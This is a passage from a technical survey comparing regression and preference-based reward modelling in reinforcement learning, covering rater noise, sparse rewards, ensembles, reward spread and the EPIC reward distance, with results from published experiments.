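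Suppose each rater adds a personal offset to every score, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ordinary noise s is 1 and different raters score the two segments, the difference between the scores has variance 2 × (1 + 2.25) = 6.5. Its information about the gap is 0.15, down from 0.5 without the offsets. A single comparison of two equally good segments gives 0.25, so the offsets alone change which method is better.

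In a comparison, one rater judges both segments at the same time, so any offset in that rater's judgments shifts both equally and cancels. Scores can recover some of this benefit if each rater scores many segments and the experimenter subtracts that rater's average. This works only if the raters saw similar segments, because otherwise it also removes real differences in quality. Subtracting the average also can't correct for a rater who drifts within a session or uses only the middle of the scale.

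Comparisons don't remove disagreement among raters about what is good. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry model can arise even if no rater answers at random. In its derivation, each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters, the choices of a randomly selected rater follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Asking the same rater again would then give the same answer, so only new raters would reduce the noise.

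Sun and colleagues also point out that a dataset for fitting a reward model typically compares each response only once. By contrast, one public ranking of 130 language models used more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. Because each response has only one label, its noise can't average out, so the network has to reduce it by combining labels from similar responses.

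### Ratings against preferences when both are biased

People's ratings can also distort the reward itself. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies this in single-step tasks. The agent learns from a fixed dataset, with a separate estimate for each state and action.

They assume that a rater's average rating is an increasing function of the true reward, so it ranks actions correctly but can stretch or shrink the gaps between their rewards. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, for rewards between 0 and 1. True rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03. Individual ratings are also noisy, and the noise is occasionally extreme.

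Their learning algorithm averages the ratings of each action and subtracts a penalty from actions with few ratings, so that one lucky rating doesn't mislead it. They prove two ways in which this can go wrong:

- **Poor coverage.** If the dataset is only guaranteed to include the best actions, there are tasks where the algorithm keeps losing a fixed amount of reward however large the dataset is. The penalty uses only the variance of the noise, which understates how often extreme ratings occur.
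- **Shrunken gaps.** If the dataset covers every action evenly, the squared ratings can slow learning so that the loss falls only as n^−1/4. Halving it then takes 16 times as many ratings, where a rate of n^−1/2 would need 4 times as many.

For preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model without bias, they give an upper bound on the loss that falls as n^−1/2. But the constant in this bound can include a very large factor, about 22,000 with rewards between 0 and 1 and 100 state-action pairs. This factor is 1/[p(1 − p)] for a gap of 10, and it is large because comparisons of very unequal items carry almost no information, as in the table above.

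After comparing biased ratings with unbiased preferences, Ji and colleagues give both the same bias, in a task with one state and two actions and with well-behaved rating noise of variance σ². The number of ratings needed to find the better action is then less than 0.25σ² times the number of preferences needed. By this result, ratings need fewer samples whenever σ is 2 or less, on a scale where the average ratings lie between 0 and 1.

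The constant is uncertain, because the Fisher information calculation for two nearly equal actions gives a ratio of about σ², which makes ratings and preferences equally informative at σ = 1. The difference doesn't matter when the task reward is known, because σ is then zero and ratings are better under either formula.

Ji and colleagues conclude that preferences work well in practice because people's preferences are less biased and less noisy than their ratings. This is a reasonable but indirect inference from the success of preference learning, and the error rates that Shah and colleagues measured are better evidence for it.

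The restriction to one step also hides a problem with distorted ratings. Suppose one route gives rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 1.0, and another gives 0.8 and 0, for a total of 0.8. If a reward model learns the squares of these rewards, the totals become 0.5 and 0.64, and the agent takes the wrong route even though the model ranks every step correctly.

### Squared error and the largest rewards

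Regression has a second disadvantage even when the labels are exact. Squaring the errors makes large ones count far more than small ones, and large errors tend to occur where the rewards are large.

Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in 99% of transitions and equal 10 in the other 1%. If a network has only learned to predict the average reward, about 0.6, the rare large rewards account for 91% of its loss. Training will therefore concentrate on those rewards, and differences among the ordinary transitions will have little influence until the network fits the large rewards well.

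The loss can even favour a model with the wrong order. Take the three segments worth 0, 1 and 10 again:

| Predicted rewards | Total squared error | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 10 (smaller two swapped) | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0, 1, 8 (correct order) | 4 | 0.31 |

Squared error is lower for the model that swaps the two smaller rewards, while the preference loss is much lower for the one with the correct order. This conflict disappears if the network can fit all three values exactly, so it matters most when capacity, data or training time is limited. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the varying scale of rewards made regression harder on their simulated robots, though they did not test this explanation separately.

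Dividing every reward by 10 makes training numerically easier but leaves the largest rewards with the same share of the loss. Clipping, which replaces every reward above a limit with the limit itself, reduces their share, but then the model can't learn the difference between a large reward and a moderate one.

Concentrating on large rewards can be reasonable, because an error of 2 in a reward of 10 changes an agent's return more than an error of 0.2 in a reward of 1. It is harmful when the agent mostly has to choose between behaviours whose rewards are small and similar.

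### What ambiguous labels do to regret

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of label noise by making a growing share of their synthetic preferences ambiguous. Each task had a ten-dimensional state and two actions. In the main task, the two actions' true rewards differed by at most 4. They replaced the probability that the first action wins with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the training comparisons. They then fitted a small network and measured its regret on clean test data.

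Regret rose and varied more between runs as the share of ambiguous labels grew. The pattern was the same under the Bradley-Terry model and a similar model with Gaussian noise, and for two other reward functions. Luo and colleagues did not test regression, so the experiment shows how sensitive preference fitting is to this kind of noise, but not whether regression would be less sensitive.

Regret rises because ambiguous labels, which are on average coin flips, reduce the information in the training data. If 80% of labels are coin flips, an action that should win 98% of the time wins only about 60% of the time. It still wins more often, so unlimited data would reveal the right order. But for two nearly equal actions, each label carries only 0.2², or 4%, of its original information, so the 16,384 training comparisons are about as informative as 655 clean ones.

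The Fisher information calculation shows that close comparisons reveal the most about the size of a gap. Luo and colleagues recommend clear preferences instead because they aim to choose the best action, and a large gap leaves more room for error in the learned reward.

Regret is provably at most a constant times E^(1/(3 − 2α)), where E is the mean squared error of the learned reward and α ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values when near-ties for the best action are rarer. If E falls a thousandfold, the bound falls tenfold when α is 0 and almost a thousandfold when α is close to 1. The bound depends on the learned reward only through its error, so it also applies to models fitted by regression.

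### Assuming that some answers are random

With the 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the predicted probability that the first segment wins becomes:

0.9 / (1 + e^−Δ) + 0.05

This correction keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, which limits the damage from occasional rater errors. Suppose the model gives one segment an advantage of 9 and a careless rater picks the other. The plain Bradley-Terry loss for that label is 9.0, which pushes the network strongly to shrink the gap. The corrected loss is 3.0 and would hardly rise if the gap were larger.

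The correction removes the bias only if the assumed rate is right. If raters really answer at random 20% of the time, a true gap of 9 is estimated as about 2.8, even with unlimited data. If the real rate is 2%, the better segment wins 99% of the time, which is more than the model can predict, so fitting pushes the estimated gap up without limit. Simulated teachers with adjustable error rates let an experimenter measure the effect of such a mismatch.

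The correction also doesn't recover the information that random answers destroy. Even with the right rate of 10%, a comparison between equally good segments loses 19% of its information, and one between segments 4 units apart loses 77%. The correction doesn't fix systematic errors either. For example, if raters consistently prefer a robot that looks graceful to one that moves faster, the model will learn to reward grace over speed.

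### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of models fitted to the same task, such as the reward networks whose outputs Christiano and colleagues normalised and averaged. They usually fitted three networks, each to a random sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement. The same method works for regression, where the labels already put the models' outputs on a common scale.

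Averaging reduces estimator variance because the networks make partly different mistakes. If each of K networks has variance v, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their average has variance:

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/K

With three networks and no correlation, the variance falls to a third of v. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to two thirds, and even an unlimited number of networks would not bring it below half of v. Some correlation is inevitable because the networks are trained on overlapping data and usually have the same design.

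Averaging therefore reduces errors that come from random initial weights and resampling, but not errors that all the networks share, such as those caused by biased raters, missing data or too little capacity. In the gridworld of Michaud and colleagues, for example, a missing goal always meant success in the training data, so several networks could easily have learned the same wrong rule.

It is hard to tell how much the ensemble helped Christiano and colleagues, because removing it also meant choosing comparisons at random. They had been using disagreement between the networks to decide which pairs to send to raters, a method that made performance worse on some tasks. Disagreement is a reasonable measure of estimator variance, but it can be close to zero where all the networks are wrong in the same way.

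## Does the learned reward come out sparse or dense?

Regression on single transitions fits the true reward at each step, so a perfect fit to a sparse reward is also sparse. Labels for whole segments only partly determine the reward of each step, so the learned reward can be denser than the true one. The density of the learned reward affects how hard the model is to fit and how fast a policy learns from it.

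### Why predicting zero looks accurate

If 1% of transitions have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a network that outputs 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.01, because the rewards barely vary. A network that outputs 1 on half of the rewarded transitions and 0 everywhere else has an error of 0.005, so a model's error means little until we compare it with the all-zero network's error.

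This also happens outside reinforcement learning. *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) shows that regression models trained mostly on common values can end up predicting only those values, and argues that researchers have largely ignored this problem outside classification.

Sparse rewards are even harder to learn if the network can't pinpoint when they arrive. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) studies this problem in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined runs, scored by a learned reward model. That reward model trains alongside the policy rather than beforehand, but it faces the same fitting problem. In one task, a robot pushes a block into a bin and gets a large reward on the step when the block first touches the bin, a moment the camera doesn't clearly show.

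If the reward is 1 and is predicted one step early, the model makes two errors of 1, for a total squared error of 2. Predicting no reward gives a total of 1. If the reward is equally likely to fall on any of ten steps, the best prediction is 0.1 on each, which lowers the total only to 0.9.

Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward model missed many of the sparse rewards in all four environments they checked for this problem. On a simulated desk with three tasks to complete in order, the model did not reliably detect the completion of the second task, and the policy got stuck after the first. Completing a task earned a reward of 300, while an ordinary step typically earned between 0 and 10. Larger reward networks made almost no difference, so a lack of capacity was probably not the cause.

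### What the remedies distort

*Rebalancing* means showing the network rewarded transitions more often or giving them more weight in the loss. When Lee and colleagues drew half of their training sequences from those with sparse rewards, the agent learned faster on the desk tasks, so imbalance was part of the problem.

Rebalancing is harmless if the network can recognise every rewarded transition, but it inflates the predicted reward for ambiguous ones. When 1% of transitions are rewarded, each rewarded transition needs 99 times the weight of an unrewarded one for the two groups to count equally. If a tenth of the transitions that look identical to the network have a reward of 1 and the rest have none, ordinary squared error would lead it to predict their average reward, 0.1. With the extra weight, the best prediction is 9.9/(9.9 + 0.9), or about 0.92, so an agent would treat a 10% chance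 of reward as nearly certain.

*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives a more careful correction from the frequency of each label. In a synthetic test, simple reweighting did better than ordinary squared error, but its errors grew as the data became more skewed, while the paper's loss stayed accurate. That loss is meant for models that should perform well when every label is equally common, such as one that estimates age from photographs of both children and adults. A reinforcement learning agent needs a prediction of the average reward it will actually receive, so the balanced loss gives the wrong prediction for the ambiguous transitions above.

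Another remedy is to treat the reward as a category and train a classifier with the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives a rewarded transition a probability of 0.001, its loss is 6.9, while the squared error would be just under 1. The classifier therefore has a stronger incentive to find rare rewards, and its ideal output is still the true probability. The distortion comes from converting that output back into a reward:

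- Choosing the likelier category deletes every reward with a chance below 50%.
- Using the log-odds gives a transition with a 1% chance of reward a score of −4.6, so the agent pays a large penalty on most steps.
- Rewards of many sizes need a fixed set of categories, which limits their range or precision.

DreamerV3 already used a loss of this kind, which splits each reward between the two nearest values on a fixed scale, but it still missed the sparse rewards. Squared error also failed on the desk tasks, and absolute error did much worse. The best prediction under absolute error is the median, which is 0 for any transition rewarded less than half the time.

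Lee and colleagues instead smoothed the labels over time. A window of nine steps turns a reward of 1 into nine rewards of 0.11. Predicting the smoothed reward one step early gives a total squared error of 0.025, which is now lower than the 0.111 from predicting no reward. Smoothing improved performance on the desk, robot-hand and earthmoving tasks. On the desk task, it helped with all three loss functions they tried.

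The results were worse in Crafter, a game with 22 achievements, each rewarded once. Smoothing helped the model predict rewards for 15 of the 19 achievements that agents reached, but two of the three smoothing methods lowered the agent's score. Both of those methods move part of each reward to earlier steps, so the model has to predict it before the agent earns it. The researchers suspected that this caused false positives, and found more of them when smoothing moved rewards to earlier steps than when it moved them only to later ones. Moving rewards only to later steps also gave the best scores of the versions they compared, and they proved that it preserves the optimal policies, provided the state includes the history, because it amounts to potential shaping.

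Smoothing also can't help an agent that never reaches a reward. *SLOPE* (2026) compares smoothing with a reward based on learned potentials, on robot tasks that originally had no dense reward. Smoothing failed on the harder tasks, such as picking an object out of a hole, because it spreads a reward over nearby steps but doesn't guide an agent far from the reward.

### Small errors against a single reward

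A policy learns from total reward, so errors that look negligible on one step can matter over a whole run. Take a run of 1,000 steps with a single true reward of 1:

- If the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6.
- If the model is 0.01 too high on every step, the errors add up to 10.

Both are larger than the true return. If the true reward were 1 on every step, the same errors would change the return by about 0.16% and 1%.

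The loss can hide this problem. On these 1,000 steps, a network that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.001. A network that is perfect except for the constant bias has an error of 0.0001, ten times lower, even though the bias adds ten times the true return to the predicted return.

A constant bias does no harm when every episode has the same length, but real errors differ between states, and a frozen reward network repeats the same error each time the agent returns to a state. In the gridworld with γ = 0.99, an agent that moves back and forth between two squares with errors of +0.05 collects a discounted total of 5, while the goal is worth at most 1. The calculation with independent errors is too optimistic because training pushes the agent towards errors that raise its reward.

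If the experimenter knows that the reward is always 0 or 1, rounding the model's output removes all the small errors, but it also rounds an output of 0.49 on a rewarded step down to 0, which misses the reward completely.

### Ties between segments with no reward

Preference fitting also has an imbalance problem. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a reward, a 25-step segment has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of containing no reward, and both segments in a random pair lack rewards about 60% of the time.

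| Steps with a reward | Both empty, 1-step segments | Both empty, 25-step segments | Both empty, 100-step segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% | 82% |

Rewards that come in clusters would make empty pairs more common still.

A program that compares true total rewards cannot rank two segments that both contain no reward. Christiano and colleagues labelled such pairs as ties, (½, ½). They report that these ties were relatively common in Atari games with sparse rewards, but never made up a large majority of the data, because they compared clips rather than single states. In their view, ties still give the model significant information "as long as they are not too common".

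Ties train the reward model to score all unrewarded behaviours equally. If the model wrongly predicts a reward gap of 2 between two unrewarded segments, its loss on the tie is 1.13, above the minimum of 0.69, so fitting shrinks the gap. But ties can't be used to locate the rewards. If every pair is a tie, a constant reward fits perfectly and gives the policy nothing to learn from.

When ties dominate, the loss also becomes a poor measure of progress. With rewards on 0.1% of steps, even a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.66, because its loss on every tie is 0.69. A model with a constant reward has an average loss of 0.69.

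The experimenter can also label ties at random or discard them. A program that samples its choices from the Bradley-Terry model picks a random winner when neither segment contains a reward. On average, these labels have the same training effect as (½, ½), but a network with few labels may fit the random choices. Discarding ties leaves only about 5% of random pairs of 25-step segments when 0.1% of steps have a reward.

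When the reward is known, experimenters can easily avoid wasting labels by pairing rewarded segments with empty ones. Some ties should stay in the data, because otherwise little prevents the model from predicting different rewards for empty segments.

If every label takes the same effort to collect, preferences still have one advantage over regression on single transitions, because each label covers more steps. With rewards on 0.1% of steps, 1,000 transitions contain one reward on average, while 1,000 pairs of 25-step segments contain about 50. Regression on segment totals has the same advantage. If the environment's code supplies the labels automatically, regression can use the reward of each of the 50,000 steps in those segments.

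### How credit spreads to neighbouring steps

A segment label doesn't show which step earned the reward. Suppose a five-step segment ends on the goal and has a total reward of 1. A model that gives 1 to the last step and 0 to the others fits this total, but so does a model that gives 0.2 to every step.

Networks tend somewhat towards spreading the reward over several steps. The steps just before the goal often look like the step that reaches it, and a network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. A penalty on squared outputs also favours spreading, since five rewards of 0.2 have a sum of squares of 0.2, compared with 1 for a single reward of 1.

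Segments that stop just short of the goal are evidence against a spread-out reward. If such a segment contains four of the steps worth 0.2, the model predicts a total of 0.8, but the true total is 0. Regression on totals penalises this error directly. In preference data, the evidence comes from ties between these segments and empty ones far from the goal. If the experimenter discards those ties, the spread-out reward fits every remaining label, because a segment that reaches the goal still has a higher total than one that stops short. Keeping ties should therefore make the learned reward sparser than discarding them would.

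A denser reward can guide an agent before it first reaches the goal, but it doesn't necessarily work like potential shaping, where an agent that moves away from the goal loses the reward it gained by approaching. If every step near the goal earns 0.2, an agent could stay nearby and collect more reward than it would get for reaching the goal.

Christiano and colleagues found that on their simulated robots, they would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips using single frames. This fits the idea that spreading credit across steps helps, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because clips also show the model many more steps per label.

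### Are learned rewards better shaped than the true one?

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward might be "slightly better shaped" because it gives positive rewards to all behaviours that typically come before high rewards. Rewarding these earlier behaviours might help guide learning.

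They did not test this explanation. The true rewards in these tasks already depended on distances, positions and speeds, so the benefit can't have come from making a sparse reward dense. The learned rewards were also normalised, which can change how well an algorithm learns, and training on them was less stable than training on the true reward. A small average advantage could partly reflect those differences or chance.

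Two of their results with human labels have a clearer explanation: the raters supplied guidance that the synthetic labels did not contain. They asked raters to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, and the robot trained on those preferences did better than one trained on synthetic labels. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether preference fitting itself improves a reward.

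To test the original suggestion, an experimenter could freeze the learned reward, then train new policies on it and on the true reward, with the same normalisation and many random seeds. If the learned reward still did better, the experimenter could find the potential that best explains the difference between the two rewards and add only that potential to the true reward. If policies then learned as fast as they did on the learned reward, shaping would be the likely cause. Using one-step segments would be a further check, because they contain no neighbouring steps for credit to spread to.

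### When the model learns advantages instead of rewards

There is also a theoretical reason why human preferences might produce a dense reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens if people choose by regret but the fitting algorithm assumes that they choose by total reward. Their answer is that the network learns the *optimal advantage*:

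A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. The optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages. The standard algorithm fits numbers whose sums over each segment explain the choices. If the choices follow regret, the optimal advantages are such numbers.

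In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, the true reward is the same whichever way the agent moves. The optimal advantage shows immediately whether a step was good. It is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because a step away is wasted and the agent needs another to undo it.

Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The highest reward available in every state is 0, so no policy can get a total above 0, and an agent gets exactly 0 by always taking the best action. Potential shaping with V* as the potential produces the same reward. In principle, the agent doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it can take the action with the highest reward in each state.

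Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 small tasks, using 100,000 noise-free preferences generated by the regret model. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, learned faster on the fitted advantages than on the true reward, and faster still on the exact advantages. So the learned signal can be dense in a way that helps learning, but only if preferences follow regret. Christiano and colleagues generated their synthetic labels by comparing total rewards, so this mechanism can't explain their result with those labels.

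Fitted advantages also contain errors, which matter most in loops, where the agent returns to a state it has already visited. Without discounting, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop whose fitted advantages sum to even slightly more than 0, so it never finishes the episode. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent always finishes, even in tasks where it should keep going.

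Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted advantages as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method did better from the highest loop total and whether the best policy ends the episode. Adding segments that run past the end of an episode, the earlier remedy for an unknown constant, moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

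### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Even a dense, accurate reward teaches slowly if it scores the policy's current behaviours almost alike. *Policy-gradient* algorithms, which researchers use to train most language models on rewards, raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable score, that score changes at a rate of:

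π(y) × [r(y) − r̄]

Here π(y) is the current probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If two responses are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the rates are +0.25 and −0.25. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, they are +0.005 and −0.005. The ranking is the same, but learning starts 50 times more slowly.

The theorem of Razin and colleagues, introduced earlier, gives a minimum training time that grows as reward spread falls. Their proof shows that low spread makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so training can't speed up quickly. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others, which is enough for fast early improvement.

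Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the preferences. The researchers fitted five reward models to those preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the compared responses came from the policy. They also shrank the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five fitted models, with all rewards normalised to the same scale.

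| Reward used for training | Reward spread | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Fitted, none from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with low spread improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the data, spread had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of spread and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low spread, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere.

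The advantage of a fitted reward over the true one appeared in the first couple of passes. With longer training, the gains from fitted rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell as the policy exploited errors in the fitted ones. High spread doesn't make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest spread produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward.

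All five fitted models used preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether regression would have given less spread. The choice of training data did affect spread, which doubled when the pairs came from the policy itself. For sparse tasks, accurate regression should reproduce the low spread that the true reward gives a beginner policy.

*MMR1* (2025) supports the same idea. It proves that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient update on a prompt is at least proportional to that prompt's reward variance, and uses this result to choose which prompts to train on.

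Some algorithms compensate for low spread by sampling several responses to each prompt and dividing the differences in their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. This magnifies the reward model's errors along with its real distinctions. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the problem in image generation, where two widely used reward models give almost the same score to different images for one prompt. The division makes training concentrate on tiny, often meaningless differences, and the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

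### When partial credit holds a policy back

More spread and a denser reward don't always help either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that can give one excellent response (reward 1), one mediocre response (0.8) or various bad ones (−1). How fast a response gains probability depends on its current probability as well as its reward, so the mediocre response gains faster if it is much more common than the excellent one. The policy then settles on the mediocre response and can take arbitrarily long to move away from it. If the mediocre response is wrongly given a reward of −1, the policy moves directly to the excellent one.

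One experiment tested this by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 only if the response satisfied both. When the model initially found one constraint much easier, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both.

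Overall spread can be misleading here. If the model satisfies the easy constraint 90% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time, independently, the variance is 0.025 with partial credit and 0.009 with the all-or-nothing reward. But 90% of the variance with partial credit comes from the easy constraint, which the model already usually satisfies.

When the two constraints started out about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues also found cases where one constraint was much harder and partial credit led to fast learning of both constraints, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. The starting probabilities therefore don't fully determine which reward is better.

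## Which method did better when both were tried on the same control tasks?

Which method did better has depended on the number of labels and what each label contained. Preferences did much better on simulated robots when each method received 700 labels. Regression recovered the true reward more closely when it received a separate label for each of several million steps. None of these experiments changed only the loss, so differences in the data may also have affected the results.

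### Robots and Atari games without a visible reward

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated-robot tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs, and seven Atari games. On each task they compared agents trained on human preferences, synthetic preferences or the true reward. They covered the score on the Atari screen so that the reward model couldn't use it. They also removed a penalty on large joint forces from the robots' rewards, because people can't see forces in a video.

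| Tasks and labels | Number of labels | Runs averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, synthetic | 700 | 5 | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Robots, synthetic | 1,400 | 5 | Slightly better than the true reward |
| Robots, human | 700 | 1 | Usually slightly worse than synthetic labels |
| Atari, synthetic | 3,300 | 3 | Matched or came close to the true reward on BeamRider and Pong |
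| Atari, human | 5,500 | 1 | Similar to or slightly worse than synthetic labels on most games |

The other Atari games were harder. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained with synthetic labels learned more slowly than agents trained on the true reward but eventually came close to their performance. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched the true-reward agents.

On the robot tasks, 700 human labels were about as useful as roughly 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often gave about the same result as 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and uneven labelling speed may explain why human labels were less efficient on Atari.

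Some of the gap may come from the contractors' instructions rather than from noise, because the instructions only approximated the true reward. For the one-legged hopping robot, for example, contractors had to prefer movement to the right and use height to break ties. A contractor who followed this rule perfectly could still disagree with the true reward. The human results also come from single runs, and one of the researchers gave the labels on two of the robot tasks, so small differences between human and synthetic labels are uncertain.

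Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 labels take less than an hour. Teaching the hopping robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons, but that task has no known reward, so it can't be used to compare regression with preferences.

### Replacing the comparisons with true totals

To test regression, Christiano and colleagues changed the labels and kept the rest of their algorithm. A program supplied the true total reward of each segment, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimising squared error. They used 700 synthetic labels and five runs for the robot tasks, and about 5,500 labels and three runs for Atari. The regression result for BeamRider is an exception, averaging only two runs.

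Comparisons worked much better on the robots. On Atari the two methods often performed very differently, but neither was consistently ahead.

The researchers thought the likely reason was that the robots' rewards varied widely in size, since large rewards dominate squared error. On Atari they had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to predict only the reward's sign. They left the robots' rewards unclipped because their relative sizes matter for learning.

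The contrast between the two sets of tasks fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the Atari experiments also used images instead of joint positions, a different reinforcement learning algorithm and about eight times as many labels. The researchers had also worked out their training settings in early experiments with comparisons, and regression may have needed different ones. A direct test would be to rescale the robots' rewards in several ways and check whether regression improved.

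The experiment used the same number of labels for both methods, but the labels carried different information, since a comparison leaves out the size of the gap between two segments' totals. If each regression label was one segment's total, 700 labels covered 700 segments for regression and 1,400 for comparisons. If the program instead supplied both totals for each pair, regression had strictly more information and still did worse.

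A shortage of information is unlikely to be the whole problem. Apart from penalties that the researchers added for falling over, the robots' true rewards were second-degree polynomials of the network's inputs. For a robot described by 20 numbers, that polynomial has 231 coefficients. Linear regression could find all of them from 700 exact totals if the segments were varied enough. The neural network was not given the polynomial form, so the result mainly shows that a general-purpose network was hard to train on a few hundred totals.

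### Measuring the reward without training a policy

All of these results come from policies, which can fail even when the reward model is right. The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), avoids this problem. It takes two steps to compute.

The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with:

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

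S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently, and E is the average over those draws. For a small example, take three squares in a row with potentials of 0, 1 and 2, a true reward of zero everywhere, and γ = 1. The shaped reward for moving from the first square to the second is 1. The correction has three parts:

- The average shaped reward for moving from the second square to a random square is 0.
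- The average for moving from the first square to a random square is 1.
- The average between two random squares is 0.

The corrected reward is 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, which is the true reward. The same cancellation works for any potential.

The second step is to measure the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is about 0.71 when the two rewards are uncorrelated.

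Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the wrong reward is at most proportional to this distance. The bound requires the coverage distribution to include the transitions that the best policies make, and it is looser if those transitions are rare. A large distance doesn't guarantee a bad policy, because in some environments the agent's actions barely affect its return.

### Regression, preferences and demonstrations in a maze

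Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to PointMaze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They fitted one reward model by regression and another to preferences between five-step segments. They trained two more with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from expert demonstrations by training a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learning agent's. The labels came from a program with access to the true reward, and the demonstrations came from an expert policy trained on that reward.

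They then trained nine new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. In the table, distances are multiplied by 1,000, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used | Distance, random policy's transitions | Distance, expert's transitions | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
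| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The regression-fitted reward was two to three times closer to the true reward than the preference-fitted one, but this made no clear difference to the policies in the original maze, where the 95% intervals for the true reward, regression and preferences all overlap.

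With the wall moved, the preference-fitted reward produced the best policies, with an interval of −5.22 to −4.88, compared with −7.14 to −5.82 for the true reward. Regression gave about the same result as the true reward, as a close copy should. A less exact copy can happen to be easier to learn from, perhaps because of shaping or scale, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

The 95% intervals for the distances are within 1% of the mean for all four learned rewards. Each repeated measurement used a new sample of transitions but the same reward models, so the intervals don't measure how much refitting both models would change the distances.

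EPIC can also miss a serious error if the coverage distribution leaves out the place where it occurs. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. On the expert's transitions, Mirage's EPIC distance was 0.05, far below regression's 33.7, but policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4. On the mixed transitions, which include more of the maze, its distance rose to 397.

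### Why the order reverses inside a small square

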